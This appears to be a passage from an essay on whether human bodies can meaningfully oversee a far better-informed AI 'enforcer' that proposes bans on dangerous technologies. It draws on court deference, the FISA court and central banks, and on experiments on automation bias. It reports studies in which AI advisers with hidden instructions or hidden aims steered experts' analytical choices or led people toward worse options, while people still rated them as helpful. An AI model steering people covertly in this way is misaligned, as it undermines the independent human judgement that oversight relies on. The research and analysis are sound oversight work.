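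The same dispute over nuclear power led to the best-known statement about expert predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power stations to assume that permanently buried waste would leak nothing, though it admitted this was uncertain because water might get into the burial site. Bazelon's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. and Consolidated National Intervenors* (1982) struck down this rule because the rule kept the uncertainty from affecting any licence.

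In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court reversed the lower court by eight votes to none. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential". If a listing body adopted this rule, it would check the enforcer's claims least when they concerned new and extreme dangers, which are the claims that matter most.

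O'Connor also reasoned that the assumption served a limited purpose, the commission had deliberately overestimated other leaks in the same table, and the challengers hadn't disputed that the odds favoured safe burial. She checked that the commission had disclosed the main ways it could be wrong, including earthquakes, meteor strikes and people digging into the site. A layperson can make that check, but it is weak protection against a dishonest adviser, who can list harmless uncertainties and leave out a serious one. The prediction remains untested, because more than forty years later the United States has no permanent burial site for spent fuel from its power stations.

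### Whether the standard of review changes the result

For forty years, American courts also deferred to agencies about what the law means. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, a judge had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if she thought another reading was better. The court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its legal powers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

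The change is a rough natural experiment. Between May and July 2024, judges' instructions changed while their knowledge of chemistry and finance stayed the same. The experiment is only rough because judges are trained to interpret laws, and *Loper Bright* did not change the test for reviewing an agency's factual and scientific conclusions. Legal and scientific questions are hard to separate, though. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent gave the example of deciding when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law, which takes some biology.

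The best evidence from before the change comes from *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), which examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*.

| Standard | What the court does | Interpretations | Agency won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* | Accepts any reasonable reading of an ambiguous law | 1,166 | 77.4% |
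| *Skidmore* | Gives the agency's view more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent | 168 | 56.0% |
| De novo | Decides for itself | 117 | 38.5% |

In the other 107, the court did not choose a standard, and agencies won about two-thirds of the time.

Agencies won twice as often under *Chevron* as when the court decided for itself, but Barnett and Walker accept that their figures can't show what caused the difference. Judges had some choice over which standard to apply, and one who already disliked an agency's reading could look for a reason not to defer. Judges also had discretion within *Chevron*, because the court first had to decide whether the law was clear. Agencies won only 39 per cent of the cases that ended at that step but 93.8 per cent of those where the court found the law ambiguous, so a judge could reach almost either result by deciding how clear the law was.

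Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, tried to get around this problem by comparing whole periods. He used language models to search about 500,000 published federal decisions since 1875 for disputes over an agency's reading of the law and identify who won. In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60 per cent of the time before 1937, a period when courts had relatively little duty to defer, and about as often in the two more deferential periods that followed. He also found no consistent effect when he compared the same judges and agencies before and after each change in the rules.

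Agencies might have acted more boldly when they expected deference, and so lost as often as before because their cases were weaker. Stiglitz thinks this would hide only part of the effect. He prefers the explanation that judges are short of time, and siding with an agency is usually the easiest way to deal with a long technical file, whatever the rules are. He notes that Justice Harry Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the draft opinion in *Chevron*, perhaps from relief that he could stop thinking about the case. If Stiglitz is right, more staff and fewer cases would make a listing body more independent than a stricter rule about deference would. He suggests testing his explanation with the 1978 law that expanded the appeals courts by about 35 per cent, but he hasn't yet done so.

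Counts of how often agencies have won in court since *Loper Bright* disagree. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper Bright in the Lower Courts*, found that agencies won 52 of 91 lower-court cases in the first 14 months, or 57 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent under *Chevron*. They won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court decided that Congress had meant to leave the matter to the agency's discretion. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, found that lower federal courts struck down new rules almost 84 per cent of the time in the first six months. But a Justice Department lawyer said in January 2026 that agencies' win rate had stayed at around 60 per cent, according to Shaw (2026), in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg ‘Tsunami’*. *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies*, which covers 173 cases from before and after the ruling, reports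 that agencies' win rate rose by 8.5 per cent.

These samples differ too much for an average to be meaningful. A new rule that an industry has quickly challenged in court is a very different case from a routine deportation order. Outcomes also vary with the judges. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB’s Court Tests* reports that the federal labour board won 62 per cent of its cases before panels of only Republican appointees, nearly 30 per cent lower than its rate before panels of only Democratic appointees.

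Like any agreement rate, a lower win rate for agencies wouldn't show that judges had become better at telling an agency's correct readings of the law from its mistaken ones, so supporters and opponents can interpret the same figure differently. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the drop to 57 per cent as a sign that judges are doing their job. The counts can't settle whether they are, because nobody has an independent list of which agency readings were correct. The counts do suggest that new instructions can change how often a reviewer says no, perhaps modestly.

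### Secret evidence from one side

In all of these cases, the companies or campaigners who opposed the agency could hire their own experts. By contrast, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government. Congress created it in 1978 to rule on requests to monitor suspected foreign spies and terrorists inside the country. It meets in secret, and the target normally never finds out. A listing body would be in a similar position if the enforcer said that a hazard was too dangerous to discuss with anyone else.

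Between 1979 and 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received about 33,900 applications and refused 11. Critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in letters to senators that the figures covered only final applications. The court's lawyers read drafts first and asked questions, and the government then often changed a weak application or withdrew it. In a three-month count that year, the court found that its questions or decisions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of the matters before it.

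Later official statistics support him. In 2017 the court dealt with 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 as submitted, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 in full. It therefore modified or refused 29 per cent of applications, although it fully refused fewer than 2 per cent. This fits Aghion and Tirole's warning that an agent won't propose what he expects the principal to reject.

But a judge who narrows an application may still believe every false statement in it. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four successive applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A different judge had approved each one. The FBI hadn't told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had given it information about his dealings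 with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say Page was "not a source". The Justice Department later conceded that at least two of the four applications had lacked sufficient grounds.

Horowitz next examined 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the supporting file for four of them, and he found errors or poorly supported statements in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 each. The Justice Department reviewed the same 29 applications and concluded that only two errors were material and that neither invalidated the surveillance. Its conclusion deserves some suspicion because the department was reviewing its own work. If it is roughly right, though, the judges had approved mostly sound claims with sloppy paperwork, and the Page case was unusual.

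Horowitz caught what the judges had missed because he could read the FBI's files and question its staff. An applicant who chooses which facts to include can satisfy even a very capable judge, and access to the underlying records protects against this better than intelligence does. This protection might fail with an AI enforcer, whose records could be too large or too obscure for any human inspector to read.

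In 2015 Congress told the court to name at least five outside advisers and normally appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law. These advisers have less power than the special advocates who represent excluded people in some British closed hearings. The court did not appoint one for the Page applications, which involved familiar law and incomplete facts. An adviser might have asked whether Page had ever worked with another agency, but would have had to rely on the FBI for the answer.

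### Setting the goal and leaving the method to experts

Central banks know more than politicians about interest rates, and they act too often for a parliament to study every decision. In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of independence. A bank with goal independence chooses its own aims, such as how much inflation is acceptable. A bank with instrument independence chooses how to meet its aims, mainly by moving interest rates. They thought central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence.

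Britain's arrangement follows this closely. The finance minister sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the bank's governor must write a public letter explaining why. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) has more freedom over its goals, since the law makes stable prices and maximum employment its goals without giving numbers. The Fed chose its own 2 per cent inflation target in 2012.

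Applying this model to dangerous technologies would nearly abolish the listing body. People would choose a goal, such as keeping the chance of a catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year with as few bans as possible, and the enforcer would choose the bans. People would then have to judge whether the enforcer was meeting the goal, rather than judge individual hazard claims.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should insulate a public body from politics. The body's goal should be clear, and others should be able to monitor its progress. People's preferences about the goal should be reasonably stable. The body's tools should work, and using them should not require major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. There should also be a commitment problem, meaning that politicians would be tempted to abandon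 the goal when it became inconvenient. For instance, a government might cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to its successor. Tucker thinks expertise alone doesn't justify insulating a body from politics, because experts can give advice without being in charge.

An AI enforcer would meet some of these conditions. Most people want to avoid a catastrophe, and politicians might well lift an unpopular ban too early. But nobody knows from experience how bans on unbuilt technologies work, whereas central bankers have adjusted interest rates for generations. A ban can also be a major choice about who loses, because it can wipe out an industry or delay a cure. Tucker's conditions therefore favour leaving the list with a political body, even one that knows much less than the enforcer.

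### Whether the Fed's rate-setters improve on their staff

Inside the Fed, a committee of senior officials sets interest rates after reading forecasts from a large staff of economists. Members are hardly amateurs, but they have less time and fewer people for forecasting than the staff do. Christina and David Romer tested in 2008 whether the members' own forecasts added anything, in *The FOMC versus the Staff*. They used the forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth that the committee published twice a year from 1979 to 2001, and compared them with the forecasts the staff had prepared shortly before. They then looked for the combination that best fitted what happened:

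outcome = *a* + *b* × (staff forecast) + *c* × (committee forecast) + error.

If the committee members knew something useful that the staff had missed, the best combination of the two forecasts would give theirs a weight above zero. For inflation and unemployment, the best weights were about zero on the committee's forecast and about one on the staff's, so someone who had both should have ignored the committee's. There was little sign that the committee's forecast helped predict growth either.

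The members had seen the staff's figures and could have copied them. Where their own figures differed, the differences were mostly noise, much like the changes Raz's investor makes when he overrules his adviser on a hunch. The Romers also found evidence that these differences influenced interest rates, so the committee seems to have acted on them.

Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent replied in *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012) that members of the Federal Open Market Committee may have been describing a bad scenario rather than the most likely outcome, and choosing interest rates that would work tolerably well even then. If so, it would be unfair to score their figures as ordinary forecasts. A listing body that planned for the worst would look like a poor forecaster for the same reason. But the committee published the figures as its members' forecasts, so this defence works only if the members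 meant something other than what they published. A simpler objection to comparing their forecasts with the staff's is that each member assumed whatever interest rates he or she thought appropriate, while the staff made their own assumption.

The Romers' result is probably the closest thing to a direct test of whether well-informed overseers improve on better-informed experts, and it is discouraging. But it covers only forecasts. The committee also decides how much unemployment is worth risking to bring inflation down, which can't be settled by a better forecast.

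### Powers to overrule the central bank

Politicians in some countries can still take over monetary policy in an emergency. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the British Treasury can, after consulting the bank's governor, issue an order directing the bank on monetary policy if the Treasury is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and it can't last more than three months. No government has used the power, even when inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022.

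Australia's 1959 law makes the disagreement more public. If the treasurer and the Reserve Bank can't agree, the government can set the policy itself, but it must accept responsibility and give Parliament a statement of its own reasons and the bank's. No government has used this power either. An official review in 2023 recommended abolishing it, and the government proposed to do so but kept it after objections, including some from former treasurers. In September 2024 the Greens demanded that the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, use it to force a cut in interest rates, but he refused.

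Nobody uses this power, and it's hard to tell why. Its existence may be enough to keep the bank attentive to the government, or politicians may be afraid of taking the blame. The Australian procedure would still suit a listing body that wanted to reject an enforcer's claim, because the public would see both sets of reasons and know who had decided. It would work less well for secret hazards.

The United States has no equivalent power, although Congress can change the Fed's goals by law. The president appoints the Fed's governors but can dismiss them only "for cause", which has generally meant misconduct or neglect of duty. President Trump repeatedly demanded lower interest rates in 2025, and in August he tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. She denied the allegations and sued to keep her job. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, revealed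 that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about a building renovation. He called the threat a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates.

Neither dispute required anyone to show that the Fed's forecasts were wrong. A politician who can remove or prosecute experts doesn't have to out-argue them. Governments could likewise cut WHO's funding or dismiss a drug adviser. People might have no such power over an AI enforcer. That would protect it from a president who wanted a favour, but it would also keep the public from replacing it when they had good reason to.

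### Judging results when success means that nothing happens

Overseers who judge results don't have to follow the experts' reasoning. Anyone who buys food can tell when inflation is high, and statisticians outside the central bank measure it every month. The bank can still blame high inflation on bad luck, but that excuse becomes less believable if the problem lasts several years.

Suppose that a competent central bank keeps inflation near its target in 80 per cent of years, and an incompetent one in 40 per cent. If a bank succeeds in eight years out of ten, that record is about 28 times as likely for the competent bank:

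(0.8 / 0.4)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.6)² ≈ 28.

Ten years are therefore enough to be fairly sure which kind of bank it is.

Now suppose that the chance of a technological catastrophe would be 1 per cent a year without an enforcer, and that a perfect enforcer would remove it. A decade without a catastrophe would then be certain with a perfect enforcer and 90 per cent likely with a useless one, so it is only about 1.1 times as likely with the perfect one. It would take about 333 such quiet years to provide evidence as strong as the central bank's ten years. Even if the danger were 10 per cent a year, it would take about 32 years.

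People also can't tell from quiet years whether an enforcer is careful or bans far too much. An enforcer that stopped all biology research would have an excellent record of preventing engineered plagues. A sensible goal would have to count the harm done by bans too, just as the Fed has to consider jobs as well as stable prices. But that harm is hard to count, because the medicines that a ban prevents never appear in any statistics.

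Financial regulators have a milder version of this problem, since a year without a banking crisis is only weak evidence that banks are safe. After the 2008 crisis they relied more on stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a hypothetical disaster and so give overseers something to measure before a real one. The results depend heavily on which disaster regulators choose. The Fed's main scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with very low interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a sharp rise in interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the Fed's test, but the 2022 scenario would have done little to expose this weakness.

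## Experiments on people and groups given automated advice

Psychologists can measure how often people accept false advice by planting it themselves and counting who follows it. A drug commission's votes don't show how many false claims it would have accepted, because nobody has a list of the false ones. Some of the best-known early experiments with planted advice used simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers now run similar ones with current AI models.

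Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated system didn't report it. A listing body would do this if it overlooked a dangerous technology because the enforcer never mentioned it. People make a commission error when they follow a system's mistaken instruction without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. A listing body would do this if it banned a harmless technology because the enforcer called it dangerous, even though the body's own files contained a contrary test result.

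### The flight-simulator experiments

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave wrong instructions on six more. Skitka warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map, which were on the same screen, were always right, so they could check every message.

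| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 94% | 82% |
| 6 that the aid failed to report | 59% | 97% |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong instructions | 35% | Nearly all |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

(Skitka scored the unreported events leniently, counting any response as correct.)

The students with the aid did the right thing on 94 per cent of the events where its advice was good, and followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Their discrimination, the difference between these two rates, was about 29 percentage points, which is poor but better than the zero they would have scored by following every instruction. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent of the students followed all six.

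On average the students thought the aid's instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They followed the aid despite considering it fairly unreliable, probably because the joystick task needed constant attention and a message is quicker to read than a row of gauges. If so, the result is a better guide to how a listing body would behave with an hour to decide than with six months.

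Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the experiment should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall than those without it. The aid raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on events it got wrong. If the students' habits stayed the same, the aid would have helped overall as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a listing body could not do.

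In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether a second person would help by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. They also varied the training and whether participants were prompted to verify the aid's instructions. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions.

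The crews did surprisingly badly. The students in the earlier experiment missed 41 per cent of unreported events. Two people who each missed that many, watching independently, would both miss the same event only about 17 per cent of the time. The second person apparently made almost no difference, perhaps because each relied on the other to watch the gauges, or because both relied on the aid. Mosier's group found that the problem persisted in crews of professional pilots.

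Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing a problem the system failed to flag). A plausible reason is that a trained person can check a wrong message but has no prompt to look for a missing one. A listing body that trained its members to question hazard claims might similarly get better at rejecting false ones but remain just as likely to overlook a technology that the enforcer had left out.

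Mosier, Skitka and Heers had earlier studied professional pilots who flew computerised aircraft. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. For example, a pilot who had shut down an engine because of a false fire warning might recall other signs of a fire. So people who honestly explain why they accepted a claim can still describe checks they never made.

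### Groups that share an adviser

Committees have time to talk, unlike cockpit crews, who have to act within seconds. In 2023, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues compared groups with individuals on a slower task, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Everyone received predictions from an AI model. The groups relied on the AI more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overturned a wrong prediction, they were more confident in their decision than individuals were. The groups' decisions were also fairer by one measure, which compares accuracy across different groups of defendants.

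Greater reliance of this kind doesn't necessarily improve discrimination between true and false claims. Suppose individuals accept 80 per cent of an adviser's true claims and 60 per cent of its false ones, and discussion raises these figures to 90 and 70 per cent. The gap between the two rates is still 20 points. The group would be more accurate than the individuals if most of the claims were true, but it would also be more likely to accept a false claim from the enforcer.

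Chiang's groups used an ordinary predictive model, which could not argue with them. Current models can give reasons, which seem to matter. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, AI recommendations had little effect on their own, but with a justification they changed people's answers about as often as pressure from a human majority did. An enforcer would presumably justify its claims at whatever length the listing body wanted.

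It is hard to find an experiment that gives a deliberating committee factual claims from a current model and counts how many false ones the committee accepts. Some recent work instead gives one person several AI advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, each participant made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AIs. This is relevant to a body that consults several models, but it can't show whether its members would correct each other.

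### The analyst trial of October 2026

The most informative recent experiment on people working with a current AI model is a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). It tested whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic's own account of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), starts from the usual assumption that they do.

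Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered members subsidised advice on running their farms. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the scheme to every farm or end it, and considered the scheme worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 or 4 per cent. Each analyst had to submit an estimate of the effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

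The task involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out along with the options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Their levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | How much each group changed over time |
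| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only farms enrolled in the scheme |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the scheme | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip picked one option, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue for it. The agent also had to be honest, not alter the data, and switch if the evidence clearly favoured the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

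On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have chosen it about 50 per cent of the time. Analysts picked a given option about 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent of the time when it favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points.

Many analysts may have had no opinion. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, in 77 per cent of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An analyst who has no view on how to weight farms gives up little by accepting a sensible suggestion.

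More worryingly, the agent also moved people who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, they switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. They may have switched because the agent's argument was good. But a coin toss decided which side the agent argued, so another analyst with the same view would have heard a good argument for keeping it if the coin had landed the other way.

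The agent's effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). With only 50 people, the trial was too small to distinguish a small effect from none. The agent's preference may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted, but that result was even less certain.

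But the analysts' recommendations depended on the earlier decisions. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the four analytical coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the 86 per cent. Still, it suggests that an adviser can largely determine a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing how people calculate the figure behind it.

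### What the analysts said about their decisions

Afterwards, 52 per cent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their choices accurately, but when justifying them, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences. Those who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

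Experts gave incomplete accounts of what influenced them long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this influence, while the agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and their own judgement.

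Given these results, a listing body's written reasons are poor evidence that it judged independently, though publishing those reasons would still help outsiders find mistakes. A report that sounds like the members' own work could consist largely of the enforcer's arguments, which the members might believe they had thought of themselves.

### How far the trial generalises

The agent also seems to have improved the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. However, use of the agent wasn't randomised. People who declined it may have been less skilled or less interested in the task, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference the agent caused. If it caused even half, telling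 experts to work without AI to keep them independent would lead to many more serious errors and slower work.

Herdağdelen and colleagues list several limitations of their study. It used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but the sample was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

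The agent was also following explicit instructions to take sides, so the results might overstate an ordinary agent's influence. But ordinary agents have preferences too. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, but if every member of a listing body used the same model without them, the members would probably all lean the same way.

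### Why it matters that neither option was wrong

The 86 per cent figure measures how much the result depended on the adviser instead of the person who signed the report. Most research on automation bias counts mistakes, but this trial had no right answer, so an analyst who followed the agent every time made no error. The figure also does not measure how well analysts could tell true claims from false ones, because there were no false claims to reject.

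Hazard claims involve many decisions like those about the farms. Someone estimating the risk from a new way of editing microbes must decide which past accidents are comparable, how many people will be able to use the technique, and how quickly vaccines will arrive. Experts could defend more than one answer to each question.

Suppose a body lists any technology with more than a one-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and its estimate for one technology depends on four such questions. If it settles all four in the reassuring way, the estimate is one in 400. Each alarming answer multiplies the estimate by 1.6. Two alarming answers raise it to about one in 156, which is still below the threshold, and three raise it to about one in 98, which is above.

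Now suppose that the body follows the enforcer's preference on each question 86 per cent of the time, independently. If the enforcer prefers the alarming answers, the chance that at least three of the four are alarming is

0.86⁴ + 4 × 0.86³ × 0.14 ≈ 0.90.

If it prefers the reassuring answers, the chance is

0.14⁴ + 4 × 0.14³ × 0.86 ≈ 0.01.

The body would list the same technology 90 per cent of the time with one enforcer and 1 per cent of the time with the other. Both enforcers could be honest, and nobody checking the report for errors would find any. I chose these numbers to illustrate the point. The adviser's preferences matter most for technologies near the threshold, and a technology with a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe would be listed whichever enforcer gave the advice.

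This both supports the rubber-stamp argument and shows a gap in it, because a body could be excellent at telling true claims from false ones and still leave every debatable question to the enforcer. The body could ask for the estimate under both answers to a debatable question, just as it could ask for estimates under different definitions of a catastrophe. But the analysts in the trial could also have asked about alternatives, and often they didn't.

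### An adviser with a hidden aim

In an experiment published in September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim of steering people towards worse options, whereas the agent in the analyst trial had argued honestly for reasonable ones. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work, before and after consulting an adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best and the others to be recognisably worse, including a product that didn't exist. Some people had a neutral adviser, some had one with the hidden aim, and some had one that also used established persuasion techniques.

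The manipulative advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 points in the emotional ones. Most people still called these advisers helpful:

| Decisions | Neutral adviser | Adviser with a hidden aim | Hidden aim and persuasion techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
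| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

A favourable rating was therefore almost no evidence of honesty. In the financial decisions, people were only about 1.1 times as likely to call the neutral adviser helpful as the one with the hidden aim. Unfavourable ratings were more informative, since the adviser with the hidden aim received them about five times as often (13.2 against 2.5 per cent). In the emotional decisions, even unfavourable ratings barely helped to distinguish the two advisers. So if a listing body surveyed its members about the enforcer, a few complaints might deserve more attention than a high average score.

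These people were making hypothetical choices about ordinary products, and many could have discovered with a quick search that a recommended tracker didn't exist. It is discouraging that they didn't, but this is better evidence of how much effort people make than of what they can detect. Ordinary users seldom check even when it is easy. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to confirm that a summary matches its source.

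### People who overrule the machine

Other studies have found much less deference. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about staff after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. Those who saw the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who saw the expert's.

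Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it among the public in the second experiment, where it was no stronger for the algorithm than for the human expert, but not in the experiment with civil servants. Shortly before the civil servants took part, a scandal had broken over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in wrongly accusing families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more careful.

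This is good evidence that people don't defer to machines merely because they are machines. It is weaker evidence against the rubber-stamp argument, which would apply equally to an all-knowing human. Someone who follows an algorithm and an expert equally often might be sceptical of both or defer to both.

A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova comes closer to measuring whether people can tell good automated advice from bad. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a computer gives each case a risk score. For a time, a fault made the system miscalculate some scores, which created a natural experiment. Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

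So these staff accepted good advice more often than bad advice in real cases, without needing to understand the statistical model or know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so some of the scores must have seemed odd. The students in the flight simulator also had independent, perfectly accurate information, but they mostly ignored it when the aid gave a wrong instruction. The hotline staff had more time, and assessing the family was already their job. This suggests that a listing body needs its own evidence, and that its members need to study that evidence as a normal part of their work.

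Some radiologists have resembled Raz's investor, who did worse by overruling his adviser on a hunch. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses an experiment in which an AI tool read chest X-rays better than two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. Their patients would have done better if the radiologists had deferred more. A listing body that often overrode an excellent enforcer's confident claims would leave real hazards off the list.

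### How much expertise helps

Appointing better-informed members should help a listing body if knowledge protects people from bad advice, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), human tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching, sometimes with wrong suggestions from an AI. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 76 per cent. When they saw only the AI's reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

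Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the work into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. A listing body under pressure to clear a backlog would discourage this way of working.

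An automated aid can even make experts less accurate. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the assistance. Six people is too few for a firm conclusion, but a decline is plausible, because the best readers lose the most accuracy by following an aid that is less accurate than they are. This problem wouldn't arise with an enforcer that was more accurate than every member of the body.

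In all these cases the experts knew the subject roughly as well as their adviser did, or could check its answers with some effort. A virologist on a listing body would be in the same position when judging claims about familiar viruses, but she might be no better than a lawyer at judging claims about a kind of machine that nobody has built.

### Conditions that no experiment has covered

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, but a listing body might take advice from the same enforcer for decades. Its members might learn which of the enforcer's claims to doubt, as experienced colleagues do with each other, but they might also stop practising the skills they needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI erodes the abilities that human oversight depends on. Theirs is a position paper, though, and nobody has followed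 a committee long enough to find out which effect is stronger.

The stakes were also low in most of these experiments. The students received course credit, and the farming cooperative was fictional. The main exception is the hotline staff, who worked there permanently and whose mistakes could leave a child in danger. But they handled many similar cases, and each knew things about a case that the computer didn't. Nobody has tested a body deciding on a single claim that might concern the survival of a civilization. Stakes that high could make members check more carefully, or make them afraid to reject any claim.

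No experiment has used an adviser that knew far more than its audience about every relevant question. The students could have checked the advice by looking at a gauge, and the analysts could follow the agent's arguments about farm data. Both groups did poorly largely because they didn't use abilities they had, which better habits might correct. People who couldn't check a claim would presumably do worse, but these studies can't show how much worse.

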